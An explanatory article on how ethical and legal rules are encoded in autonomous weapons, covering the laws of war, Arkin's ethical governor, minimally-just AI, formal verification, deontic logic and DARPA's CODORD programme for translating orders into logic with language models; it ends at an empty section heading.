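# Encoding ethical rules in autonomous weapons: how constraints are written, reconciled, tested and overseen

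## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and three ethical theories

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since the 2000s, engineers and ethicists have tried to write ethical limits for such weapons as conditions that software can check before the weapon fires. They have drawn these limits from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and from three traditions of moral philosophy: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Many critics hold that no rule, however well written, could make it right for a machine to decide to kill a person, and some governments want a treaty to restrict these weapons.

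### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is unchanged.

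Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has already selected. A missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is semi-autonomous even though it steers itself. The selection must be fairly specific, so an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank is too general to count. A drone ordered to "destroy those four tanks" is therefore semi-autonomous, but a drone with the same camera and image-recognition software is autonomous if its order is "destroy any tank of this model in the valley". An autonomous weapon is still autonomous when a person watches it and can stop it, provided it can fire without waiting for that person. The directive classes such a weapon as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

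Other definitions are wider or narrower. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations counts the anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. The US directive excludes mines. According to the same explainer, France bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but permits "partially autonomous" ones. Whether a government can truthfully say it has no autonomous weapons can therefore depend on the definition it uses. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this lack of agreement as a practical problem for the US military and recommends updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

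Decision-support software sifts intelligence and sensor data and recommends targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Because a person selects the target, the US definition does not class the attack as autonomous, however much of the work the software did. Some analysts think this software deserves more attention than it gets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day inside Iran in the 2026 war, citing this as an example of AI's growing part in finding targets. At that rate, forces would engage one target every 86 seconds, around the clock. Many people work in parallel, so the figure does not show how long each of them had to think, but it gives some support to de Roucy-Rochegonde's worry that the operator may become a "rubber stamp" for the machine.

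When a person decides whether to act on a system's recommendation to attack, that person can supply the moral judgment, well or badly. An autonomous weapon attacks without that step, so it has only the ethical constraints that its designers and commanders put into it beforehand.

### Reported use by late 2026

Armed forces had not put autonomous weapons into wide use by November 2026, according to AFP. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes much the same view to activists, who would have reason to give a high estimate. They say drones that strike independently have been used in a few instances but not rolled out generally. AFP adds that analysts have noted their use by Russia in Ukraine and in US attacks in Iran. Tan mentions a Russian drone called the V2U, citing Ukrainian intelligence, which dates it to February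 2025 but has an interest in the matter because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

More detail is available on two incidents in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of a treaty, describes both and links to press reports on each. In the earlier incident, which the piece takes from *New Scientist* and places two years before, a swarm of ten drones descended on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. Human operators had chosen the area, and AI identified the targets within it. The evidence that AI identified the targets is the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in how capable such drones appear. *Ars Technica* described the attack as a one-time test.

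The other incident, which the piece takes from the *New York Times*, happened in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to its operators in flight and steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim", which would make the drone autonomous under the US definition. If they had chosen that particular gas station, however, the drone looks closer to a semi-autonomous weapon that missed. Either way, the deaths seem to have resulted from a flying error, which a rule about which targets the drone may choose would not have prevented.

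### The rules that govern an attack

Four principles of IHL matter most for what follows, and one invented case illustrates all four. An enemy crew has parked a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse and is preparing to fire on a town. A family of four is inside the house, and a drone overhead has found the launcher.

Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and only if no other rule of IHL forbids it. Destroying the launcher serves such a purpose, but burning the farm's grain store afterwards does not. A commander cannot use necessity to excuse breaking those other rules.

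Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. The drone may aim at the launcher and its crew but not at the family. If a crew member throws down his weapon and raises his hands, he is no longer a lawful target, even though he is still in uniform. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

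Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Killing the family, though terrible, might be lawful if the strike prevents an imminent barrage. It would almost certainly be unlawful if the launcher had broken down and its crew had abandoned it. The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect from the information available at the time, so a bad outcome alone does not make an attack unlawful. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm.

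Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and the moment that will do the least harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. If the launcher will drive away from the house in ten minutes, and waiting would do the town no harm, the drone should wait. The 1977 protocol places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which at the time could only mean people.

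Rules of engagement are orders that specify when force may or must be used in a particular mission. They must stay within IHL but are often stricter. A rule such as "no strike within 200 metres of an occupied house without brigade approval" would hold the drone back even if a lawyer judged the attack proportionate.

Commander's intent is the commander's stated purpose and limits for the mission, meant to guide subordinates in cases the orders do not cover. Suppose the commander has written, "Keep rockets off the town until the evacuation ends at noon." At five past twelve, the launcher is still a lawful target and brigade has approved the strike, but the town is empty and there is no longer a reason to risk four lives. A good lieutenant would notice this and ask for new instructions, but a machine could detect the change only if someone had given it the purpose in a form it could use.

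The Department of Defense directive relies on both kinds of instruction without defining either. The policy exists to prevent any "unintended engagement", a term it defines to include civilian harm beyond what is "consistent with the law of war, ROE [rules of engagement], and commander's intent". A weapon could therefore comply fully with IHL and still fail the directive's standard.

### One strike, three theories

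The law determines what an attacker may do, but philosophers give different answers to the moral question of whether the attacker ought to do it.

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes, so who does the killing makes no difference in itself. In the farmhouse case, they would ask how many people the rockets would kill, how many the strike would kill, and how likely each result is. Suppose the barrage would kill 20 people in the town, there is an even chance that the crew will fire, and a strike would certainly kill the family of four. Leaving out the crew's own deaths, holding fire would lead to 10 expected deaths and striking would lead to 4, so the drone should strike. If the chance that the crew will fire is only one in ten, holding fire would lead to 2 expected deaths, so the drone should hold fire. A more careful consequentialist would also count later effects, such as a shorter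 war or resentment in the province.

Deontological theories, whose best-known source is Immanuel Kant, hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would lead to a better result. A deontologist therefore considers whom the attack is aimed at and whether it treats anyone as a mere tool. In the farmhouse case the drone aims at the launcher, and many deontologists would accept the family's death as a foreseen but unintended side effect, under a doctrine called double effect. They would judge the case differently if the family belonged to the launcher's commander and the drone bombed the house to distress him so much that he called off the barrage. The choice would still be between four deaths and an expected ten, but most deontologists would forbid the bombing outright because the plan works only by killing the innocent. A consequentialist who also wants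 to forbid it has to find the reason in the consequences, for instance in what would happen to wars generally if armies adopted the practice.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from the character of the person who acts. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the commander looked for another way to stop the launcher, and whether she gave enough weight to the four lives or acted out of anger or haste. The virtues that usually come up in a military setting are courage, justice and restraint, and practical wisdom is the trained judgment of what those virtues require in a particular case. Two commanders could order the same strike with the same result, and a virtue ethicist might admire one and condemn the other. It is not obvious how to apply this to a drone, which has no character in the ordinary sense.

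These are outlines, and some versions of each theory contrast less sharply. Many deontologists allow that a large enough catastrophe can override a duty, and many consequentialists advise soldiers to follow firm rules because people calculate badly under fire. For an engineer, the theories differ mainly in the information the software needs. To apply consequentialism, it needs forecasts of harm and a common scale for comparing them. A deontological prohibition may require no forecast, but the software must reliably determine facts such as whether a person is a civilian, and sometimes it must also represent the aim of the attack.

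### How the law combines a ban with a weighing test

IHL does not follow any one of these theories. Some of its rules have the form of deontological prohibitions. An attacker may not make civilians the object of attack, kill a soldier who has surrendered, or order that there be no survivors, and no military advantage justifies an exception. Bombing the commander's family is therefore illegal no matter how many people it would save.

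Proportionality resembles consequentialism in that it weighs harm against benefit, but it is more restricted. It applies only once the target has passed the test of distinction. The law forbids harm that is "excessive", which is not the same as harm that is merely greater than the benefit, and only military advantage counts as a benefit. A consequentialist would simply count the lives in the town, whereas a lawyer must first ask how far protecting them is a military advantage, which is open to argument. The duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians is closest to virtue ethics, although the law examines the attacker's conduct rather than character.

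A program follows this legal order if it first checks whether the target is lawful, and weighs harm against advantage only if it is. If a program instead combines everything into a single score, a large enough advantage could outweigh the fact that the target is a civilian. To prevent this, the designer would have to give that fact an infinite penalty, which amounts to restoring the ban.

### The US directive

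No state has to encode any of this in its weapons, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which analyzed the directive before its 2023 revision, noted that the directive neither banned such weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The revision added neither. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nonetheless reports a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop. If so, the department could change that practice without rewriting its policy.

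The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Since it also provides for weapons that select their own targets, the judgment may evidently come before activation, when a commander decides where to send the weapon, for how long, and against what.

The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets,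 that testing has been realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Some systems are exempt, notably supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming materiel. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Under the directive, the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon have the duty to obey the law of war. The machine itself has narrower requirements. It must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input. Software can check these constraints, but they cover only time and area. The directive does not call for software that tests a target for distinction or an attack for proportionality. It also does not aim for the least possible risk. Its glossary states that minimising failures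 does not mean "never engaging targets", even though that is the only sure way for a program to keep every prohibition.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. In mid-November AFP was still giving "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to warn that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated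 to reducing civilian harm.

A related dispute concerns who may set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an AI company whose head has called current frontier systems too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against that use. The Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. In June, a Senate committee approved its own provisions on autonomous weapons and human judgment.

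### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members have discussed the subject for more than a decade, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

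One reading is that governments have at last agreed to start developing rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), by contrast, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

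The text supports both readings because of its choice of verb. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The decision was instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any member can use the consensus rule to prevent that. In the meantime, IHL applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, alongside each state's own policy.

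## Writing legal prohibitions as constraints a machine can check

The flat bans in IHL, such as the one on attacking hospitals, look like the easiest rules to turn into software because they require no forecast of harm. The fullest published design for enforcing them is the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed use of lethal force against a set of constraints and blocks any that fail. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office.

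The idea was a few years old by then. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, credits Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues with building the first rule-based governor in formal logic in 2006, and reports that even simple contradictions between rules made its behaviour hard to guarantee. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 machines with some explicit ethics in their software and distinguished top-down methods, in which designers write a theory into the program, from bottom-up methods, in which the program learns from data. Arkin's governor is top-down. People wrote all its rules, so a lawyer can read them and object to them.

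The governor sits between the software that proposes actions, which Arkin's team called the behavioural controller, and the hardware that releases weapons. It is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to regulate their speed. The governor can allow a proposed attack, change the weapon or the release point, or cancel the attack, but it never starts one.

### What a constraint contains

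Each constraint is a record with seven fields. The team published this example, which protects cultural property:

| Field | What it holds | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The body of rules behind it | Laws of war |
| Activity | Whether the rule is switched on for this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short label for people | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
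| Full description | The text of the law or order | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Classification | The principle it falls under, such as distinction or proportionality | No entry published |
| Logical form | The condition that the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

A rule's type, activity and logical form determine whether it blocks an attack. Its classification only affects the order in which the software processes the rules, and the remaining fields are for people. When the governor cancels a strike, it can show the operator which rule was responsible, and Nallur lists such explanations as an advantage of constraint-based systems.

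The software never uses the full description, so the logical form can differ from it. In this example, the description bans attacks on cultural property, but the logical form bans attacks on anyone near such property. Somebody also had to decide what distance counts as near, and the record doesn't include that distance.

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that apply on every mission, mainly those of IHL. Changing them requires "two-key permission", which normally means that two people must each authorise the change. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can be prohibitions or obligations. An officer planning a raid can therefore add a ban on firing near a particular school without changing the permanent rules. The weapon's reason to fire always comes from the mission orders, never from IHL,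 because long-term memory contains no obligations.

The activity field is a possible weak point because Arkin's team intended it partly for operator overrides. If one operator acting alone could set the hospital rule to "inactive", requiring two keys to edit the rule's text would protect very little. Changing the activity field would have to require two keys as well.

### From sensor readings to true or false

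A logical formula needs facts that are either true or false, but sensors deliver probabilities. Arkin's design assumes a perception system that assigns each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold for each class. Suppose the threshold for "combatant" is 95%. If the system is 92% certain that a figure is a combatant, the weapon may not fire, though it may move to get a better look. At 96%, the software records the assertion TargetDiscriminated on a shared list called the evidence blackboard. After that, a certainty of 96% has the same effect on the prohibitions and obligations as 99.9%.

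A high threshold protects people when the fact is a reason to fire, but it reduces protection when the fact is a reason to hold fire. If the software needed 95% certainty before recording a cemetery, it would not record a site that was 60% likely to be one, and the prohibition would not apply. A cautious designer would set that threshold low, perhaps at 10%, and accept that the weapon will sometimes hold fire because it has mistaken a car park for a cemetery.

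The software rebuilds its list of assertions every time the controller proposes an action, so a soldier who surrenders between proposals should stop being a target, provided the sensors detect the surrender. The whole design relies on what the team called a "major assumption", that machines can eventually tell lawful targets from unlawful ones despite the fog of war. The governor does not provide this ability.

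### The order of the checks

The governor considers an attack only while three conditions hold: the weapon has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then runs through its checks in a fixed order:

1. If the perception system has not identified the target with enough certainty, the weapon does not fire.
2. If any active prohibition is true, the weapon does not fire. "True" here means that the banned situation exists, for example that the target really is near a cultural landmark.
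3. If no active obligation is true, the weapon does not fire.
4. If the attack has passed all of these, the software looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and it cancels the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

Leaving aside the harm calculation, the logic fits on one line. Let D mean that the target is sufficiently identified, F₁ to Fₙ the prohibitions, and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations. An attack can go ahead only if

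D AND (NOT F₁) AND … AND (NOT Fₙ) AND (O₁ OR … OR Oₘ)

A single true prohibition therefore overrides any number of obligations. If a planner forgets to list an obligation, the weapon holds fire when it could have fired, but a forgotten prohibition may let it attack something the law protects, and no error message will appear.

Under this formula, the weapon may carry out only the attacks it is required to make. In ordinary moral and legal thinking, many acts are neither forbidden nor required. For example, a soldier's orders may allow him either to fire at an enemy truck or to leave it alone. The governor blocks these optional attacks as well as forbidden ones. The order "you may engage tanks" creates no obligation, so a weapon with only that order would never fire at a tank unless an officer changed "may" to "must".

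The rewriting is cautious in one respect, because a weapon without orders to attack does nothing, but it also removes discretion. For example, the crew of the rocket launcher beside the farmhouse might start to dismantle it and argue, apparently about deserting. A soldier whose orders say "may" can wait to see what they do. If the orders say "must", the governor has to attack once the target is identified and no prohibition is true, unless the harm calculation stops it, and that calculation doesn't include whether the crew are about to give up.

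Holding fire can also cause harm. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that deciding not to act is itself a moral decision, in reply to writers who would keep machines from acting wherever people disagree about what is right. If the governor blocks a strike on the launcher because an officer wrote "may", the rockets can still hit the town.

### The funeral in the cemetery

The team presented two simulated scenarios to demonstrate the governor, one of which shows how it applies a prohibition. An unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs is flying a set route. Its orders let it attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". In the first zone, it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The behavioural controller proposes an attack because the team had set it to do so for every enemy target the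 aircraft identified.

The software turns what it knows into assertions, including these four:

- The target is within a kill zone.
- The target is sufficiently identified.
- The target is near a cultural landmark.
- The target is a muster, meaning a gathering of soldiers.

The governor then retrieves the active constraints and checks whether the conditions for each prohibition are true. The condition for the rule against attacks outside the mission boundaries is false because the soldiers are inside a kill zone. The condition for the rule protecting civilian hospitals is false because the only hospital on the map is in the other zone. The condition for the cultural-property rule is true because the software classes a cemetery as a cultural landmark and has identified the target. One true condition is enough to prohibit the attack, so the governor does not check obligations. The component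 that interprets the constraints sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gateway between the controller and the weapons, and the aircraft resumes its route. The planning software receives the name of the rule that stopped the attack so that it or a human commander can look for an alternative.

Suppose the funeral ends and the soldiers walk down the road, far enough that they no longer count as near it but still inside the kill zone. None of the three prohibitions now applies. If the mission orders require attacks on musters, the governor moves on to the harm calculation, which the team illustrated with a convoy near a hospital. If the orders only permit such attacks, the governor still blocks this one.

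The demonstration confirms that the logic works as intended. It is much weaker evidence about a real aircraft, because the simulator supplied the facts about the soldiers and the cemetery. A real aircraft would have to recognise the soldiers with its own sensors and would need a good map or camera to find the cemetery.

### The other parts of Arkin's architecture

Arkin saw the governor as one of several safeguards. Ethical behavioural control would act earlier, constraining the controller so that it does not propose unlawful attacks. The team left these limits out of the simulated controller so that the governor would have something to block. The ethical adaptor would change the weapon's behaviour after something has gone wrong, partly through simulated guilt. A responsibility advisor would explain the governor's decisions to the people involved, using the written descriptions in the constraint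 records.

The governor was the easiest part to add to an existing machine. Arkin's team described it as largely a "bolt-on component", which did not depend on how the rest of the robot made its decisions.

### Encoding only a few bans

Arkin's team tried to cover the whole decision to attack, from identifying the target to choosing the bomb. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think this is too ambitious and propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which would enforce only a handful of bans. A weapon with MinAI would abort an attack if it detected a protected symbol such as the red cross, a protected site, a signal of surrender, or people out of the fight because of wounds or capture. Engineers would hard-code these bans. MinAI would not encode obligations or calculate proportionality.

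MinAI also leaves the choice of target to human planners, who send its details to the weapon. MinAI can only block an attack, so a guided missile equipped with it could still be semi-autonomous under the US definition. Galliott and Scholz want the technology in ordinary weapons as soon as possible. They suggest it might prevent, for example, a missile strike on a Red Cross facility.

They call Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at the opposite approach, "maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI. They mainly object that a more complicated moral program has more ways to go fatally wrong, especially when interests conflict. They also worry that operators who rely on such a program will lose the habit of making moral decisions themselves, and that a small, disposable weapon may not have the computing power to run it. They support their doubts about advanced AI with examples such as Tay, a chatbot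 that Microsoft withdrew after it began producing offensive messages. Those examples are weak evidence about the AI of 2026, but the argument about complexity does not depend on them.

In the farmhouse example, the weapon should abort if a member of the rocket crew raises his hands. If the crew keep working, MinAI would allow the strike, because the family inside is not surrendering and the house has no red cross on its roof. The planners would have to protect the family by deciding whether the attack was proportionate. It is reasonable to leave this to the planners as long as people choose each target. On a weapon that chose its own targets, MinAI would leave most civilians unprotected, since most do not display a protected symbol.

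One objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. This is perfidy, which IHL prohibits, but some would do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that an army could compare suspicious symbols with the Red Cross's own records, and that MinAI responds only to protected objects that the planners did not expect. If planners know that a red cross is fake, they can tell the weapon to disregard it. This covers only tricks that planners discover before launch. If the enemy unrolls a red cross while the missile is in the air, the missile treats it as unexpected and aborts.

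In the cemetery example, MinAI would stop the attack if the planners did not know about the cemetery and the weapon's database or camera could recognise it. If the cemetery was on their map and they ordered the strike anyway, MinAI would let the attack go ahead because the cemetery would not be unexpected. Arkin's governor would block the strike either way.

Another objection is that small changes to an object's appearance can fool image-recognition software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on stop signs, and the software misread every one as a 45-mph speed limit. When other researchers tested the signs on software that first has to find the sign in a whole scene, it recognised all of them. Galliott and Scholz say the results differed largely because the first team had cropped the pictures perfectly by hand. The second result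 is encouraging, but recognising a stop sign is very different from recognising a weathered red cross from a fast missile at dusk. Galliott and Scholz call for further research and propose that countries share their images and code so that everyone can test them.

MinAI's proponents would also like it to become a recommended standard in legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, and adding MinAI to an existing weapon would itself require a review.

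### Proving that software keeps its rules

However many constraints a designer writes, a software bug might still let a forbidden attack through. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of situations, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a property holds in every situation the designers have modelled. The most relevant form here is model checking, in which engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a program searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks the property.

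Suppose a simplified governor uses only five true-or-false facts: whether the target is identified, whether it is inside the kill zone, whether it is near a landmark, whether it is near a hospital, and whether the orders require an attack. These give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The attack passes the logical checks in exactly one, where the target is identified, inside the zone, and not near a landmark or hospital, and the orders require an attack. A model checker can go through all 32 and confirm that the governor never approves an attack while a prohibition is true. With 20 facts there are 1,048,576 combinations, which is still manageable. Real models must also represent the order of events, such as a soldier surrendering after the weapon has selected him as a target, and this makes the number of cases grow much faster.

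In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to an autonomous aircraft's ethical choices. According to Nallur, they verified that the aircraft's software would select a plan that raised no ethical concerns or, if every plan raised some, the one that raised the fewest. Arkin's governor blocks any attack that violates a prohibition, but it cannot identify the least bad of several bad options.

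Such a proof is valuable because, as Nallur explains, any departure from a verified property must be an engineering mistake, which engineers can look for and correct. But the proof covers only the model. Nallur also objects that the method assumes designers have foreseen the context in which the aircraft will operate, and calls it unsuitable for open, changing environments.

Few environments are as open and changing as a battlefield. If the aircraft's camera fails to recognise one cemetery in 20, the software will treat "near a landmark" as false in those cases, and the prohibition will not be triggered. The governor can then approve an attack on a funeral without contradicting the proof. The proof also would not catch a mistake in the rule itself. If a programmer set "near" at 10 metres when the lawyers wanted 100, the software would provably enforce the wrong distance.

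### Rules with exceptions

The prototype governor uses propositional logic, which combines simple statements with AND, OR and NOT. Its formulas cannot express "forbidden" or "obligatory", so the record holds those words in a separate field. Deontic logic makes them part of the logic. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed deontic logic from the 1950s onwards, and it has been used mainly to analyse law.

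Newer systems add defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses a defeasible deontic logic to encode laws for robots. In this logic, a body of law consists of facts, rules, and a list of which rules override which. A strict rule's conclusion always follows when its conditions are true, while a defeasible rule's conclusion also requires that no applicable rule of higher rank contradicts it.

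Take the order "no strike within 200 metres of an occupied house without brigade approval". In defeasible deontic logic, it becomes two rules and a ranking:

- Rule 1: if there is an occupied house within 200 metres, it is obligatory not to strike.
- Rule 2: if brigade has approved, it is permitted to strike.
- Rule 2 beats Rule 1.

Arkin's governor could handle the same order with the single prohibition `HouseWithin200m AND NOT BrigadeApproval`, which is simpler than the defeasible version when there is only one exception. But orders accumulate exceptions, often from different headquarters on different days, and somebody has to rewrite the formula each time. In the defeasible version, they add a rule and state which existing rules it overrides. Defeasible logic can also express a plain permission, which the governor cannot.

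### DARPA's attempt to automate the writing

All of these designs depend on people who can turn legal language into logic, and such people are scarce and expensive. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, is trying to automate much of their work. In September 2024, it announced a programme called Human-AI Communications for Deontic Reasoning Devops, or CODORD (DARPA, 2024). The goal is software that can translate a rule spoken or typed in ordinary English into a logical language.

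Grosof (2024), in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, estimated that encoding a logical statement currently costs roughly $100 to $10,000 and takes days to months of work before the statement is reliable. Encoding 200 rules for a mission, at one statement each, would therefore cost between $20,000 and $2 million. That might be acceptable for the Geneva Conventions, which rarely change, but rules of engagement can change every week.

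Benjamin Grosof, the programme's manager, also gave bidders a worked example. In a revocable order, Colonel Smith permits Major Kinjay to air-drop equipment packages if operation Blue Falcon gets the go-ahead. The logical version records who gives the permission, who receives it and what it covers. It marks the rule as a default, which a later order can override, and applies it only if the operation's status is "green". It also limits the drop to map sector 578306, although the English sentence does not mention a location. A human expert presumably took the sector from the context. Automatic translation would also have to supply such details correctly, and a mistake about the sector could be serious if the permission were for bombs instead of equipment.

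Grosof wanted large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to translate but not to reason, because he did not trust them to reach the accuracy military users would need. A separate logic engine would draw the conclusions and show its steps. In DARPA's *Teaching AI what it should and shouldn't do*, he gives the example of a bank's compliance officer who asks whether a transaction is legal and receives the answer with a proof and citations to the regulations. In the same announcement, Robert Gerbracht, a Marine colonel, says he might one day let AI help draft orders but would need to know it could "pass my intent on, in the spirit in which it was given".

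Weapons are among the intended uses. Grosof's briefing lists "autonomy in weapon systems", and DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity*, the programme's web page, mentions applying rules of engagement and preserving commander's intent. But the briefing restricts the first version to deterministic rules and postpones probabilities. Software using these rules would therefore, like Arkin's governor, need something else to decide whether the person on the screen is a combatant.

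The programme is small by Pentagon standards. DARPA's formal call for proposals, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, limits each award to $2 million over two 12-month phases. By the end of the first phase, software should generate 40% of the logical statements in the final, human-corrected version, and the resulting answers should be wrong no more than three times as often as those from hand-written logic. By the end of the second phase, software should generate 80% of the statements, and the answers should be at least as accurate as those from hand-written logic, with no more total labour. People would still review the output, and the call excludes most automation of that review.

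At least three teams have taken part. One is at RTX BBN Technologies, a research company in the same group as the missile maker Raytheon, and works with Johns Hopkins University and Stony Brook University. According to Raytheon's *RTX BBN Technologies to empower AI to understand and apply regulatory "legalese"* (2025), this team's system keeps a person involved in the translation. Two others are at the University of Southern California and SRI International, a research institute.

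The teams' published experiments use civilian rules. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the California team's system, which turns a text into logical rules with exceptions and gives these to a language model to help it answer questions. The team tested it on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rulebook of the game Dungeons & Dragons, and found an overall improvement of 11.84% over other ways of using the models. On questions about exceptions, which matter most for orders, the gain over the best alternative was at most 5.5%. Two features would be worrying in a weapon. The language model makes the final judgment, so the answer does not have the certainty of a logical proof. The system also discards any rule that the logic engine cannot process, and if that rule were a prohibition, a governor could not detect that it was missing.

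*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), by the BBN team's partners at Johns Hopkins, measured the translation step more directly. Language models were given 6,232 problems about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing, and had either to answer directly or to translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. On the 35 hardest tax calculations, the best score was 44.4%. Many of the failed programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer. When three of OpenAI's models repeatedly failed on hard housing cases, more than 90% of the failures came from using the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was to choose the right rule but enter the wrong facts. In a weapon, the first kind of error might mean applying last week's rules of engagement, and the second might mean recording a hospital as a barracks.

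Two months later, in *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search the text of the law as they worked instead of reading it all at once. On the hard tax calculations, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 30% to 60% but lowered that of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 34% to 11%. Dou and colleagues warn against using such models as autonomous decision-makers in high-stakes settings. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so current scores are probably higher, but even a much better score on tax law would not show how well a model translates rules of engagement.

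DARPA's call for proposals includes its own test for that kind of question. An independent team is to compare each new method with hand-written logic in at least three areas, which may include autonomy. The programme was due to start in February 2025 and reach its final evaluation in November 2026. It may be running late, since BBN announced its contract only in August 2025. In late November 2026, DARPA's page for the programme listed papers from the three teams but no evaluation results.

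## Where written rules fail, and the case against giving them to machines

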